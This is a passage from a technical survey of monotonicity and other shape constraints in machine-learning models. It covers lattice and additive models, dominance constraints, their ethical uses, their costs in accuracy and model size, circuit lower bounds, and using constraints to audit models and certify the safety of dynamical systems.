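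Shape constraints are guarantees about the form of a function, including monotonicity. Many of the methods below come from researchers at Google, who released them in the TensorFlow Lattice software library. Their models store outputs at chosen inputs, so a shape constraint becomes a list of inequalities between stored numbers.

### Additive models, one curve at a time

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

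ŷ = α + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₖ(xₖ).

Changing x₁ has the same effect on the output whatever the other inputs are, so a plot of c₁ shows the full effect of x₁.

Narayan and Zhao (2020), in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, build each curve from straight segments. The developer fixes a series of points along the input's range, called knots, and training sets the curve's height θ at each one. The curve never falls if the heights never fall:

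θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θ_K.

A model trained to score coffee shops by distance alone gave sensible scores between 5 and 20 km, where it had many examples, but it rated shops 30 km away above shops 20 km away. Smoothing the curve didn't remove the error, but requiring the score to fall with distance did.

A training step can still push the heights out of order, so the software moves them back into the permitted set after each step. Some parameter settings break the rule, so this is not a hard constraint. But anyone can check a finished curve by comparing neighboring heights, while checking an ordinary network requires a solver.

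The same heights can express diminishing returns, or concavity, where each equal step along the input adds no more than the step before. With evenly spaced knots, this means

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ ≥ θᵢ₊₂ − θᵢ₊₁.

A constraint for diminishing effects requires each increase in a curve's height to be no larger than the one before. The curve for short payment delays in Chen and Ye's credit example satisfies this, because its heights of 0, 0.20 and 0.30 rise by 0.20 and then by 0.10. Developers often place knots at quantiles of the data, which are unevenly spaced, so they have to divide each difference in height by the gap between the knots before comparing them. For an input that lowers the score, such as distance, reversing the inequality makes each additional kilometer lower the score by less than the last.

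Concavity slows a score's growth but doesn't stop it. The square root of x, for instance, is concave but eventually exceeds any limit. A developer who wants a maximum score must also cap the curve, for example by treating every input beyond the last knot as if it were at the last knot.

*ParamBoost* (2026) replaces the straight segments with smooth cubic ones and tests the constraints on data about how people choose to travel. In the unconstrained model, the curve for cycling time conflicted with the expectation that a longer trip makes cycling less attractive, and the constraints corrected it. Monotonicity constraints hurt predictions more than any other kind, unless combined with constraints on curvature. The fully constrained model predicted slightly worse than the original.

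### Lattice models

Additive models sum a separate curve for each input, so they can't represent interactions. For example, they can't express that a high average rating is stronger evidence when it comes from 500 reviews than when it comes from two. Lattice models can, because they store an output for each combination of input values.

The model in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) computes a score in two steps. First, a piecewise-linear curve, called a calibrator, converts each numeric input to a fixed scale, usually 0 to 1. The learned curve for distance might resemble a logarithm, so that an extra 100 meters matters a lot nearby and hardly at all far away. Each category of an unordered input, such as a country, gets its own learned number instead. Second, the model finds the calibrated inputs' position in a lookup table and interpolates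 between the surrounding entries.

The smallest useful table has two inputs with two values each. Let r be the calibrated rating and n the calibrated number of reviews, and suppose that training produced these entries:

| | Few reviews (n = 0) | Many reviews (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating (r = 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High rating (r = 1) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Between the corners, the score is an average of the four entries, with more weight on the nearer ones:

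f(r, n) = 0.4(1 − r)(1 − n) + 0.1(1 − r)n + 0.6r(1 − n) + 1.0rn.

A shop with r = 0.75 and n = 0.5 gets 0.05 + 0.0125 + 0.225 + 0.375 = 0.6625.

The slope in the rating is

∂f/∂r = (1 − n)(0.6 − 0.4) + n(1.0 − 0.1),

a weighted average of the two differences between vertically neighboring entries. These are 0.2 and 0.9, so the slope is always between 0.2 and 0.9, and the score rises with the rating for any number of reviews. If the bottom right entry were 0.05 instead of 1.0, the second difference would be −0.05 and the score would fall as the rating rose among shops with many reviews. Gupta and colleagues prove that comparing neighbors is both necessary and sufficient for a table with any number of inputs.

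The table is not monotonic in the number of reviews, n, and it shouldn't be. The slope in n is 0.7r − 0.3, which is negative for ratings r below about 0.43, so more reviews help a well-rated shop and hurt a badly rated one. Narayan and Zhao call this a trust constraint because the model relies more on the rating when more people have contributed to it. They impose it by requiring the four entries to follow the order 1.0 > 0.6 > 0.4 > 0.1.

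A two-value table also makes concavity easy to enforce. With the other inputs fixed, the output is a straight-line function of each calibrated input. So if the table is non-decreasing in that input and the calibrator is concave, the output is concave in the raw input.

The drawback of these tables is their size. A table with two values for each of D inputs has 2ᴰ entries and, if all inputs are constrained, D × 2ᴰ⁻¹ inequalities. With 16 inputs, the most in the case studies of Gupta and colleagues, a table has 65,536 entries and 524,288 inequalities. For more inputs, developers usually combine many small tables that each cover a few inputs.

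*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) stacks groups of small lookup tables, called lattices, in layers that alternate with calibrators and linear layers. The linear layers have nonnegative weights on the monotonic inputs and unrestricted weights on the rest. Each layer's monotonic outputs become monotonic inputs to the next, so the monotonicity guarantee holds for the whole network. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses such networks to forecast cumulative probabilities, which can't fall as the threshold rises.

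Stacking layers doesn't preserve other shape constraints as reliably as it preserves monotonicity. For example, an increasing function of a concave function may not be concave. For a similar reason, Narayan and Zhao recommend caution with constraints on pairs of inputs in deep models.

### Making one input matter more than another

Dominance constraints prevent a minor input from outweighing a major one. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, define two versions, both for a model that is monotonic in a and b. Monotonic dominance of a over b requires

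∂f/∂a ≥ ∂f/∂b ≥ 0

at every point, so that a small increase in a always adds at least as much as the same increase in b. For whole-number inputs, the rule becomes f(a + 1, b) ≥ f(a, b + 1).

The credit example, in which a borrower could gain by paying later, lacked this constraint. If a counts long delays and b counts short ones, the constraint requires f(2, 0) ≥ f(1, 1). The true default probabilities satisfy this inequality, but the additive model's estimates violate it.

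The constraint is strict for an additive model because every step of the curve for a must be at least as large as every step of the curve for b. In the credit example, the second long delay adds only 0.10, while the first short delay adds 0.20. An additive model that satisfies the constraint must therefore misfit at least one record that it could fit exactly without the constraint. A lookup table with an entry for each combination can store all the true values.

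Range dominance is looser than monotonic dominance. It requires that moving a from its minimum to its maximum change the output at least as much as moving b across its own range, for any fixed values of the other inputs. In an additive model, only the total rise of each curve matters, so the constraint doesn't otherwise limit the curves' shape. The 2020 paper reports that range dominance was easier to use, and that monotonic dominance restricted the calibrators too much.

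Both versions of dominance depend on choices that can look minor. Monotonic dominance depends on units. There is no natural way to equate a dollar of income with a year of age, so the developer has to choose a conversion. Range dominance depends on the limits set for each input, and it can fail after a final sigmoid. Suppose that varying a moves a score from 2 to 10 and varying b moves it from −2 to 3. Input a has the larger range, but after a sigmoid it moves the probability by only 0.12, while b moves it by 0.83. A final sigmoid doesn't affect monotonic dominance, because any increasing function preserves it.

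Neither version stops several minor inputs from together outweighing a major one. In the score a + 0.9b + 0.9c + 0.9d, a dominates each of the other inputs, but high values of b, c and d together more than make up for a low a. Giving a safety score priority over everything else requires a stronger rule than pairwise dominance.

Dominance can improve predictions when the test data differ from the training data. Gupta and colleagues trained models to predict app installs on the "Family" category, which held 18% of the apps, and tested them on all the other categories. The squared error was 1.279 without constraints, 1.276 with monotonicity alone and 1.250 with dominance added. The differences disappeared when they split the data randomly. They had tried several dominance constraints and reported the best ones, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. In a second experiment, on weekly sales of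 811 products, they didn't have to search for the constraint, because recent weeks should obviously matter more than distant ones. The unconstrained model overfitted as they gave it more weeks of history. Monotonicity reduced the overfitting, and dominance reduced it further.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the examples so far, the constraint ruled out an error in the model. A well-known medical case is harder because the model had learned a real pattern. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that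 followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged it too risky to use because they couldn't tell what other patterns like the asthma effect it had learned. Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using additive models that also included terms for some pairs of inputs. The asthma effect was visible as a separate term, which a doctor could remove or edit.

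A sign constraint could also require that asthma never lower the predicted risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 asthma patients died (5%) and 990 of 9,000 other patients did (11%). A model with no other inputs would predict those rates. Under the constraint, the best fit gives both groups the overall rate of 10.4%. This is an improvement, because the model no longer ranks asthma patients as safer than the others, but it still doesn't estimate their risk without intensive care. That risk might be 25%, and these data contain no information about it.

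The constraint would also flatten the asthma term, so a reader of the finished model would see no sign that the death rates depend on treatment. The same distortion affects every other condition that doctors treat aggressively, including those that nobody thought to constrain. Part of the asthma effect may also survive, because the constraint applies only with the other inputs held fixed. Training can therefore move the effect to an unconstrained input that tends to accompany asthma, such as a history of lung medication. It seems safer to train an unconstrained model first, find out why any strange curve has its shape, and only then decide whether to constrain it.

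Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) examined the unconstrained curves in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict ten-year survival for 85,432 prostate cancer patients. In a survey, five clinicians marked the direction in which each input should affect survival. The team kept the inputs on which a majority agreed, discussed them with its main clinical collaborator, and settled on nine whose increase should never raise predicted survival, including age and tumor stage. The unconstrained model broke several of these rules, some where there were few patients and others where there were many. Chance is a less convincing explanation where there are many patients, so some of those reversals may reflect differences in treatment or in which patients entered the dataset.

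Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning each had a 77% chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who died. Vallon and colleagues conclude that the constraints didn't compromise performance, but equal performance is weak evidence that the chosen signs are correct. A model that ignores an input satisfies any sign constraint on it, so the constraint can't worsen the best fit more than dropping the input would. If other inputs contain the same information, even a wrong sign does little harm to the fit. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) argues on these grounds that reported accuracy losses mostly reflect the unconstrained inputs and how researchers split the data.

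### Ethical rules as constraints

A sign constraint can also express a policy. Wang and Gupta propose monotonicity constraints for two ethical principles: a model should not penalize people for good attributes, and it should favor the less fortunate when all else is equal. A constraint could require a model that recommends fines to set higher ones for longer illegal parking, or require an emergency room's scoring model to give higher priority to patients who have waited longer. Wang and Gupta call the approach deontological because it restricts how the model may treat each individual, whereas most fairness measures compare average outcomes between groups.

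They tested it with additive models on the law school records and two other datasets. The second dataset covers 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan, and the constraints ensure that paying a bill earlier never raises the predicted risk of default. The third has 619,327 requests for classroom funding on the website DonorsChoose, and the constraints favor poorer schools and projects that reach more students.

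| Dataset | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Test result without constraints | Test result with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 2 | 2 | 94.89% accuracy | 94.97% accuracy |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% accuracy | 81.60% accuracy |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% accuracy | 80.86% accuracy |
| School funding | 2 | 2 | 0.517 AUC | 0.518 AUC |
| School funding | 28 | 2 | 0.746 AUC | 0.746 AUC |

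The only clear drop in test accuracy is in the larger credit model. Wang and Gupta attribute it to chance, because training accuracy fell by only 0.09 points. But with about 6,000 people in the test set, the drop means roughly 70 more errors, and only repeated runs on other random splits could confirm that it was chance. The constraint corrected an error in the smaller credit model, which had rated people five or six months behind on a bill as safer than people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were of people three or more months behind.

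In the funding model with 28 inputs, the constraints also reduced the largest gap in positive prediction rates favoring a richer group of schools over a poorer one, from 0.0075 to 0.0026. Wang and Gupta prove a general bound on such gaps. If scores are nonnegative, the richer group's average score is at most C times the poorer group's. To find C, divide each combination of the other inputs' frequency in the richer group by its frequency in the poorer group, and take the largest result. The bound can be very loose. In their two-state funding example, the high-funding state has 80% of the rich schools and 20% of the poor ones, so C is 4. The model funds 28% of poor schools, so the upper bound on the share of rich schools it funds is 112%.

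Test accuracy is a poor measure of what is lost by imposing an ethical rule. If employers discriminated against older applicants, a hiring model that never penalizes experience will predict those employers' decisions less accurately, because the constraint is meant to keep the model from reproducing that discrimination. For the school data, the constrained model both estimates which projects will succeed on the website and applies a policy about which projects should get attention.

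### Who chooses the sign

One objection is that choosing a sign is a value judgment, though the mathematics can make it look like a technical setting. For example, Wang and Gupta note that many societies expect a juvenile not to receive a harsher penalty than an adult for the same crime, but a model that predicts reoffending may find that younger people reoffend more often. Whether youth may raise the score then depends on whether a court uses the score as a forecast or as a guide to punishment, and no dataset can settle that. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that reasonable ethical positions conflict, and that using grades and test scores to allocate benefits is open to ethical challenge.

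Even when the signs of two inputs are uncontroversial, monotonicity can also leave open the hard decision of how to weigh them against each other. If an emergency room's score must rise with both severity and waiting time, a sicker patient who has just arrived could still rank above or below a less sick one who has waited for hours. The model then learns from the training data how much weight to give waiting. A dominance constraint would make that weighting explicit, but someone would have to choose it.

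An unconstrained model also contains judgments of this kind, learned from past decisions without anyone stating them. A constraint is at least written down, so people who disagree with a sign can object to it if the developer publishes the constraints. Narayan and Zhao point out that developers can tell users before training begins that the law school model will never penalize higher grades or test scores.

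A published sign shows only the direction of an effect. A funding model that ignores poverty, for example, satisfies the rule that poverty must never count against a school. To find out whether an additive model favors poorer schools, a reader also has to check how far its poverty curve rises.

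## What the constraints cost in accuracy and size

Enforcing a sign constraint can make a model's predictions worse, even when everyone agrees on the sign. The true relation may violate the constraint. It may also satisfy the constraint but require far more units to express in a constrained network. Or the network may be able to express the relation, but training finds a worse solution. Each cause has a different remedy, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing its cause.

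### Telling the costs apart

Suppose a patient's risk of death is 12% at low blood pressure and 4% at normal blood pressure. If a model's predicted risk can't fall as blood pressure rises, it minimizes its worst error by predicting 8% for both, which is off by 4 percentage points each time. In general, such a model's worst error is at least half of the largest drop in the true function. More data, more units and longer training don't lower this minimum. In multi-agent learning, a similar mismatch between a monotonic model and the true function can keep agents from finding the best joint action.

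Adding units usually helps when the constraint is true and the network is too small, but ReLU networks with nonnegative weights can't fit a curve that levels off, however large they are. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs*, a 2025 paper on such networks, shows that they also can't approximate the larger of two inputs, max(x, y), although that function is monotonic and convex. In these networks, raising one input never weakens the effect of raising another. But raising y can weaken the effect of raising x on max(x, y), since raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 when y is 0 and nothing when y is 1.

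Tan's experiments on synthetic credit histories show how to tell a network that is too small from one that trained badly. They use a recurrent network, which reads a history one step at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary has two numbers, updated at each exposure xₜ:

eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ) and mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ)).

The first number is a running total in which older exposures count for less, and the second is the worst exposure so far. The curves g₁ and g₂ never decrease, α is between 0 and 1, and the final score rises with both numbers, so the whole model is monotonic.

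The smallest version had four parameters and could not learn a curve. When the true effect of each exposure leveled off, its ranking accuracy (AUC) was 0.009 below that of an unconstrained network. Tan reran one of the five training runs for 300 passes through the data instead of 100, and the AUC didn't change. The gap was due to the model's small size, because a version with 84 parameters, which could learn a curve, closed it.

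In another test, default depended only on the lowest exposure in the history. The two-number model reached an AUC of 0.774, close to the best possible 0.784. Tan then gave the model extra summaries, such as the plain total of all exposures, and its AUC fell to 0.647 in all five runs. The larger model could have matched the smaller one with almost no weight on the extra summaries, but training failed to find that solution.

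Constrained networks can also train more slowly. When Tan stopped every network after 100 passes, the ranking of methods on small training sets reversed. If a study trains constrained and unconstrained networks for the same short time, the constraint may therefore appear to cause a loss of accuracy that more training would remove.

### Circuits without NOT gates

The strongest results on size are about Boolean circuits, which compute with zeros and ones. A circuit's size is its number of gates. An ordinary circuit uses AND, OR and NOT gates. A monotonic circuit (usually called "monotone") has no NOT gates, so switching an input from 0 to 1 can never switch any gate from 1 to 0.

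One example is the problem of deciding whether 20 workers can each be given a different job from a list of 20. The function has one input for each pair of worker and job, which is 1 if the worker can do the job, and it outputs 1 if a full assignment exists. It is monotonic because learning a new skill never makes an assignment impossible. A monotonic circuit can compute it by checking every possible assignment, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. An ordinary circuit can use far fewer gates, with the number growing only as a fixed power of the number of workers.

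In 1985, Alexander Razborov proved that no monotonic circuit for this problem can match that growth. He also proved a lower bound for finding large cliques, which are groups of points in a network that all link to each other. But finding large cliques probably requires enormous ordinary circuits too, so the clique bound alone doesn't show that NOT gates help. In 1988, Éva Tardos found a monotonic function of graphs with an even larger gap. Ordinary circuits of polynomial size can compute it, but monotonic circuits need exponentially many gates.

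NOT gates help compute monotonic functions because they allow intermediate results that aren't monotonic. An efficient method may compute something that falls as an input rises and cancel the fall later. In a monotonic circuit, every intermediate result has to rise with the inputs, as every unit does in a network with nonnegative weights.

### From circuits to neural networks

In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) extended these results to networks of threshold units with nonnegative weights. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

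Two layers are too few to fit some monotonic data. Suppose the output should be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂ that is off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1) must also be on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), because twice the larger weight is at least w₁ + w₂. If such units raise the output at (1, 1), they also raise it at one or both of those points, where it should stay at 0. Mikulincer and Reichman's example leaves out (0, 0) and assumes that the output layer has no bias. If a bias is allowed, (0, 0) is necessary, because two units and an output bias of −1 fit the other three points.

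Mikulincer and Reichman showed that four layers are enough to fit any monotonic dataset. For n data points with d coordinates each, their construction uses (d + 2)n units. The first layer compares each coordinate of the input with the same coordinate of each data point. The second layer has one unit per data point, which turns on if the input is at least as high as that point on every coordinate. The remaining layers work like the end of the proof by Sartor and colleagues, who later extended the result to ReLU and similar units. Mikulincer and Reichman left open whether three layers are enough.

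A monotone threshold network can still need many units to fit the data. If the data points form a rising chain with a different value at each point, the first layer needs about one unit per point, because a unit that has switched on along the chain can't switch off again. Unconstrained threshold networks can fit n points with roughly √n units, so a million points would take on the order of a thousand units instead of a million.

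To approximate some functions, a monotonic network needs exponentially more units than an unconstrained one. Mikulincer and Reichman extend Tardos's function to inputs between 0 and 1 by treating each input as the probability that a bit is 1 and taking the expected output. Raising a probability can't lower that expectation, so the extended function is monotonic. If a small monotonic network came within less than 1/2 of it everywhere, rounding the network's output would give Tardos's function exactly on zeros and ones. Replacing each unit with a small monotonic circuit would then give a small monotonic circuit for Tardos's function, which Tardos proved impossible. A monotonic network with that accuracy therefore needs at least exp(dᵅ) units for some α > 0. An unconstrained network needs only polynomially many, because it can run Tardos's ordinary circuit on many random samples and average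 the results.

Sign constraints can also increase the depth a network needs. The 2025 paper on ReLU networks gives a function of n inputs that requires depth n when no weight is negative, but only depth two when the weights are unconstrained.

These theorems don't predict how much accuracy a constrained credit model would lose or how much larger it would need to be, because they concern specially chosen functions, and nobody has shown that default risk resembles them. The exponential bound also requires a good approximation at every input, so a much smaller network might be accurate on nearly all the cases that occur. The bound applies to networks with nonnegative weights, so a certified network with weights of both signs could in principle be smaller, although a network that closely approximates a monotonic function may still violate monotonicity slightly. But assigning workers to jobs is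 an ordinary problem, and the bound for it suggests that adding units may not be a practical remedy when a task involves that kind of search.

### How a true constraint can improve accuracy

A model fitted to few or noisy data changes a lot from one sample to the next, which statisticians call variance. A constraint reduces variance by excluding some of the functions that noise would otherwise produce, and if the constraint is correct, it doesn't exclude the true function.

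Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers have true default rates of 5% and 6%, but a small sample shows 7% and 5%. If the second estimate can't be lower than the first, the best fit is 6% for both. The first group's error falls from 2 points to 1, and the second's from 1 point to 0. When the sample has the groups in the wrong order, the constrained fit keeps their average and changes the gap between them from negative to zero, which is closer to the true gap. When the order is right, the fit doesn't change. So with two equal groups, a true constraint never increases the total squared error. With more data, the sample order is rarely wrong, so the constraint helps less. If the constraint is false, more data won't remove the error it causes.

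Krasnov and colleagues found an extreme case of overfitting on simple monotonic polynomials. With six inputs, an ordinary Kolmogorov-Arnold network had a median squared test error of 16,063, compared with 0.05 for their monotonic version. The true values lie between 0 and 1, so predicting any constant in that range would have been more accurate than the ordinary network. The constraint clearly prevented the overfitting in this architecture, but the comparison didn't include a standard network with ordinary safeguards against overfitting.

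The evidence from real data is weaker. Salim and colleagues added their penalty to networks that predict ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of Chicago neighborhoods. For one network and one constrained input, the best of five penalty weights reduced the squared error from 23.7 to 15.2. Half that weight gave 25.3, worse than no penalty, and such jumps suggest that much of the difference was chance. For some networks, the squared error fell but the average percentage error rose.

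### Scores on the shared benchmarks

Recent papers on monotonic networks mostly use the same few tabular datasets. Krasnov and colleagues compare their network with earlier designs on COMPAS, loan defaults, heart disease, comments on blog posts, and the fuel consumption of cars (Auto MPG). Some designs have several versions, and the table below gives the best score for each design, which slightly overstates how well those designs perform. The table reports accuracy for three datasets (higher is better) and error for the other two (lower is better).

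| Monotonic design | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Blog feedback, root mean squared error | Auto MPG, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified network | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | 0.158 | – |
| Convex, concave and bounded units | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.156 | 8.37 |
| Bounded slopes plus a linear term | 69.3% | 65.44% | 89.6% | 0.155 | 7.58 |
| Smooth min-max network | 69.5% | 65.47% | 91.3% | 0.154 | 7.51 |
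| MonoKAN | 69.0% | 65.3% | 89.0% | 0.155 | 6.2 |
| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 69.6% | 65.49% | 89.6% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

The designs perform almost equally well. On Auto MPG, which has only 392 cars, the last network's error varied by 4.2 between runs, more than the difference between the highest and lowest errors in the column. Another version of the smooth min-max network scored 0.192 on the blog data, so the choice of version mattered more there than the choice of design. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) reports that the simplest method, a plain network with positive weights, did poorly on most of six datasets, including four of these five.

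None of the methods in the table is an unconstrained network, so these scores can't show how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy. In the direct comparisons by Wang and Gupta and by Vallon and colleagues, only the larger credit model clearly lost accuracy.

The constraints also cover only 8 of 276 inputs in the blog data, 5 of 28 in the loan data and 3 of 7 in Auto MPG. The unconstrained inputs can make up for much of what a constraint rules out. Malware detectors that constrain every input lose more accuracy.

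### Comparing models with the same guarantee

Tan argues that lenders can already guarantee monotonicity without a new kind of network. They can summarize each borrower's history with statistics that never fall as an exposure rises, such as a 12-month average, and feed these to decision trees whose output is constrained to rise with each statistic. Tan therefore considers comparing constrained with unconstrained models the wrong test for lenders, and compares only monotonic models to see whether learning the summaries from data helps.

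When default depended on recent or peak exposures, the recurrent network and the trees were nearly tied, and the network's largest lead over trees with ready-made statistics was 0.004 AUC. On all five rules of this kind, the network either beat the better of two unconstrained recurrent networks or came within 0.0004 AUC of it. This comparison is an easy test of the constraint because Tan generated the data from monotonic rules built on the same two summaries that the network computes.

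Harder rules produced larger differences:

| What default depends on | Recurrent network | Trees with standard statistics | Trees with all 24 exposures | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of high exposures | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Exposures early in the history | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| Lowest exposure | 0.774 | 0.682 | 0.779 | 0.784 |

The first two models fall short because they discard information when they summarize the history. Monotonicity can't explain the gap, since all three models are monotonic. Adding one suitable monotonic summary, such as the length of the longest run, brought the recurrent network to within 0.001 of the best possible AUC each time. A researcher who had compared only the recurrent network with an unconstrained one might have blamed the constraint for the gap.

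Trees that took all 24 exposures as input trailed the recurrent network on a rule that combined recent and peak exposures, by 0.004 AUC with 50,000 training histories and by 0.018 with 1,000. The larger gap with 1,000 histories shows that a compact summary of the exposures helps when data are scarce. It doesn't show that monotonicity reduces variance, because both models are monotone.

### Beyond tables with a few known directions

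One objection to all this evidence is that researchers chose the tasks because the constraints were plausible. Someone could say in advance whether more debt should raise or lower the risk of default, and in Tan's data the constraint is true by construction. The tasks also have few inputs. The loan data have 488,909 rows but only 28 inputs per row, most of which already mean something to a lender.

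Pixels and words rarely affect the output in a fixed direction. Making one pixel brighter can make a picture look more or less like a cat, depending on the other pixels, and adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A monotonicity constraint on such inputs would usually be false, and a larger network or better training wouldn't fix that.

Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by constraining something else, as in the chest X-ray example, where the image network is unconstrained. *MonoCon* (2025) adds a monotonic network on top of the features learned by an unconstrained image network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the image most similar to a given one was in the same class 74.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% when the added network was unconstrained. The monotonic version represented images in 14 effective dimensions instead of 78,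 and some users may accept the lower accuracy for that reduction. But the features fed into the monotonic network can rise or fall as any pixel value increases, so the constraint guarantees nothing about how the output responds to the picture. Experiments that constrain layers inside the language model T5 have the same limitation.

Krasnov and colleagues constrained the response to every pixel in images of handwritten digits. Their monotonic network was less accurate than an unconstrained one with the same number of features, but doubling its features made it more accurate than the unconstrained one. That is a modest drawback. However, the last step classified each image by its nearest neighbors among the features, which isn't monotonic, so brightening a pixel could still move an image into or out of any class.

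The small penalties in accuracy and size on tabular data therefore may not carry over to a reward model that reads text directly. They are more relevant to a reward that combines a few separate scores, because there are few inputs and people can agree on whether each should raise or lower the reward. The part of the system that reads the text and produces those scores would remain unconstrained.

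## Whether constrained models are easier to audit

An auditor wants to know how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried yet. The argument that a monotonicity constraint makes this easier has four premises:

1. The guarantee covers every input the model can receive.
2. It reduces the number of inputs an auditor has to check.
3. The inputs mean what the auditor thinks they mean.
4. People who know about the guarantee judge the model better.

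Within limits, mathematics supports the premises about coverage and the number of checks. The premise about meaning often fails, and hardly anyone has tested the premise about people.

### Gaps in the coverage

A hard constraint holds for every number the model can receive, but some numbers in a dataset aren't real measurements. Credit datasets often record a missing value with a code such as −9. If a network treats that code as a count of missed payments, monotonicity forces it to rate −9 as no riskier than zero. An applicant with two missed payments can then lower their predicted risk by hiding them, even though the model satisfies its constraint.

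The method for estimating uncertainty can also break monotonicity. In Monte Carlo dropout, a lender runs the network many times and measures how much the score varies. Each run switches off randomly chosen units, so it uses a slightly different network. Tan points out that these networks may violate monotonicity if the developer enforced it only for the full trained network. An architecture that is monotonic for all parameters avoids this problem, but a solver's certificate covers only one set of weights.

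### Two corners bound a whole box

A box is the set of inputs in which each coordinate xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Every x in the box satisfies l ≤ x ≤ u, so if f is monotonic in all its inputs,

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

The corners l and u are themselves in the box, so f(l) and f(u) are its exact minimum and maximum there.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default as

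r(m, b) = 0.02 + 0.05m + 0.10b + 0.04mb,

where m is the number of missed payments and b is the share of the credit limit in use. An auditor asks about everyone with one to three missed payments who uses 20% to 60% of their limit. The lowest risk is r(1, 0.2) = 0.098 and the highest is r(3, 0.6) = 0.302. If the lender refuses applicants whose risk is above 35%, these two evaluations prove that it refuses nobody in the group.

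Finding the minimum and maximum of a monotonic function over a box takes only two evaluations, even in 20 dimensions, where the box has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 corners. For an unconstrained function, evaluating every corner might not be enough, because the extremes can lie elsewhere. For example, x(1 − x) is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1 and 0.25 in the middle.

Monotonicity saves fewer evaluations when it holds for only some inputs. In the loan data from the shared benchmarks, researchers constrain 5 of the 28 inputs. Two evaluations cover all values of those five inputs, but only for one setting of the other 23. If those 23 were all yes/no inputs, they would have about 8.4 million settings.

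An auditor may also need more detail than a minimum and a maximum. To map which applicants a lender refuses, the auditor has to divide the inputs into smaller boxes, and even cutting each of 20 ranges in half produces over a million boxes.

### Certifying systems with thousands of variables

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026) uses corner checks to prove that a system changing over time, such as freeway traffic, never reaches an unsafe state. The method requires the system to be monotonic, meaning that a higher state or input now never leads to a lower state at the next step. It also requires that any state above an unsafe one be unsafe.

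For example, suppose the water level in a tank goes from x to 0.8x + 1 every hour, starts between 0 and 3, and is unsafe at 8 or more. A simulator queried at a level of 6 returns a next level of 5.8. Because a lower level never leads to a higher next level, every level up to 6 leads to one of at most 5.8. The level starts below 6, so this single query proves that it never reaches 8.

With many variables, a neural network called a barrier certificate replaces the water level. It gives each state a number, which must be low for all starting states and high for all unsafe ones. The number must never rise past a threshold δ between the two. The paper proves that if such a system is safe, a monotonic barrier certificate exists, so searching only among monotonic functions doesn't rule out every valid certificate.

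The method divides the states into boxes and checks their corners:

- In each box that contains starting states, the highest corner must have a low enough number.
- In each box that contains unsafe states, the lowest corner must have a high enough number.
- In any box whose lowest corner is at or below δ, the state that follows the highest corner must also be at or below δ.

Training continues until every check passes or time runs out. In some experiments, the method also trained a second monotonic network to control the system.

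| System | Variables | Simulator queries | Time in seconds | Trained a controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 | No |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 | No |
| Protein production in a cell | 1,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 | No |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 9,007 | 396 | Yes |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 118 | 125 | 10 | Yes |
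| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 2,383 | 2,390 | 30 | Yes |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 | Yes |

In the oscillator experiments, the number of queries was always the number of variables plus seven. Two earlier methods that don't use monotonicity certified the population model with two variables, but neither could certify it with three within 12 hours.

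The low query counts depend on having few boxes. The paper proves that queries grow in proportion to the number of variables if the number of boxes stays fixed, but even a small system may need many boxes. A traffic model with two variables failed with four boxes and needed 103,000 when the certificate used a one-step lookahead. The 1,000-variable version used a certificate with a 50,000-step lookahead.

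The method also takes the system's monotonicity from prior knowledge, such as the physics of traffic, and doesn't check it. If that assumption is false, the corner checks prove nothing. The rule about unsafe states excludes problems where a value can be either too high or too low, such as controlling a patient's blood sugar. The paper notes that any system can be embedded in a larger monotonic one, but its experiments cover only systems that were already monotonic.

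### Explaining a single decision

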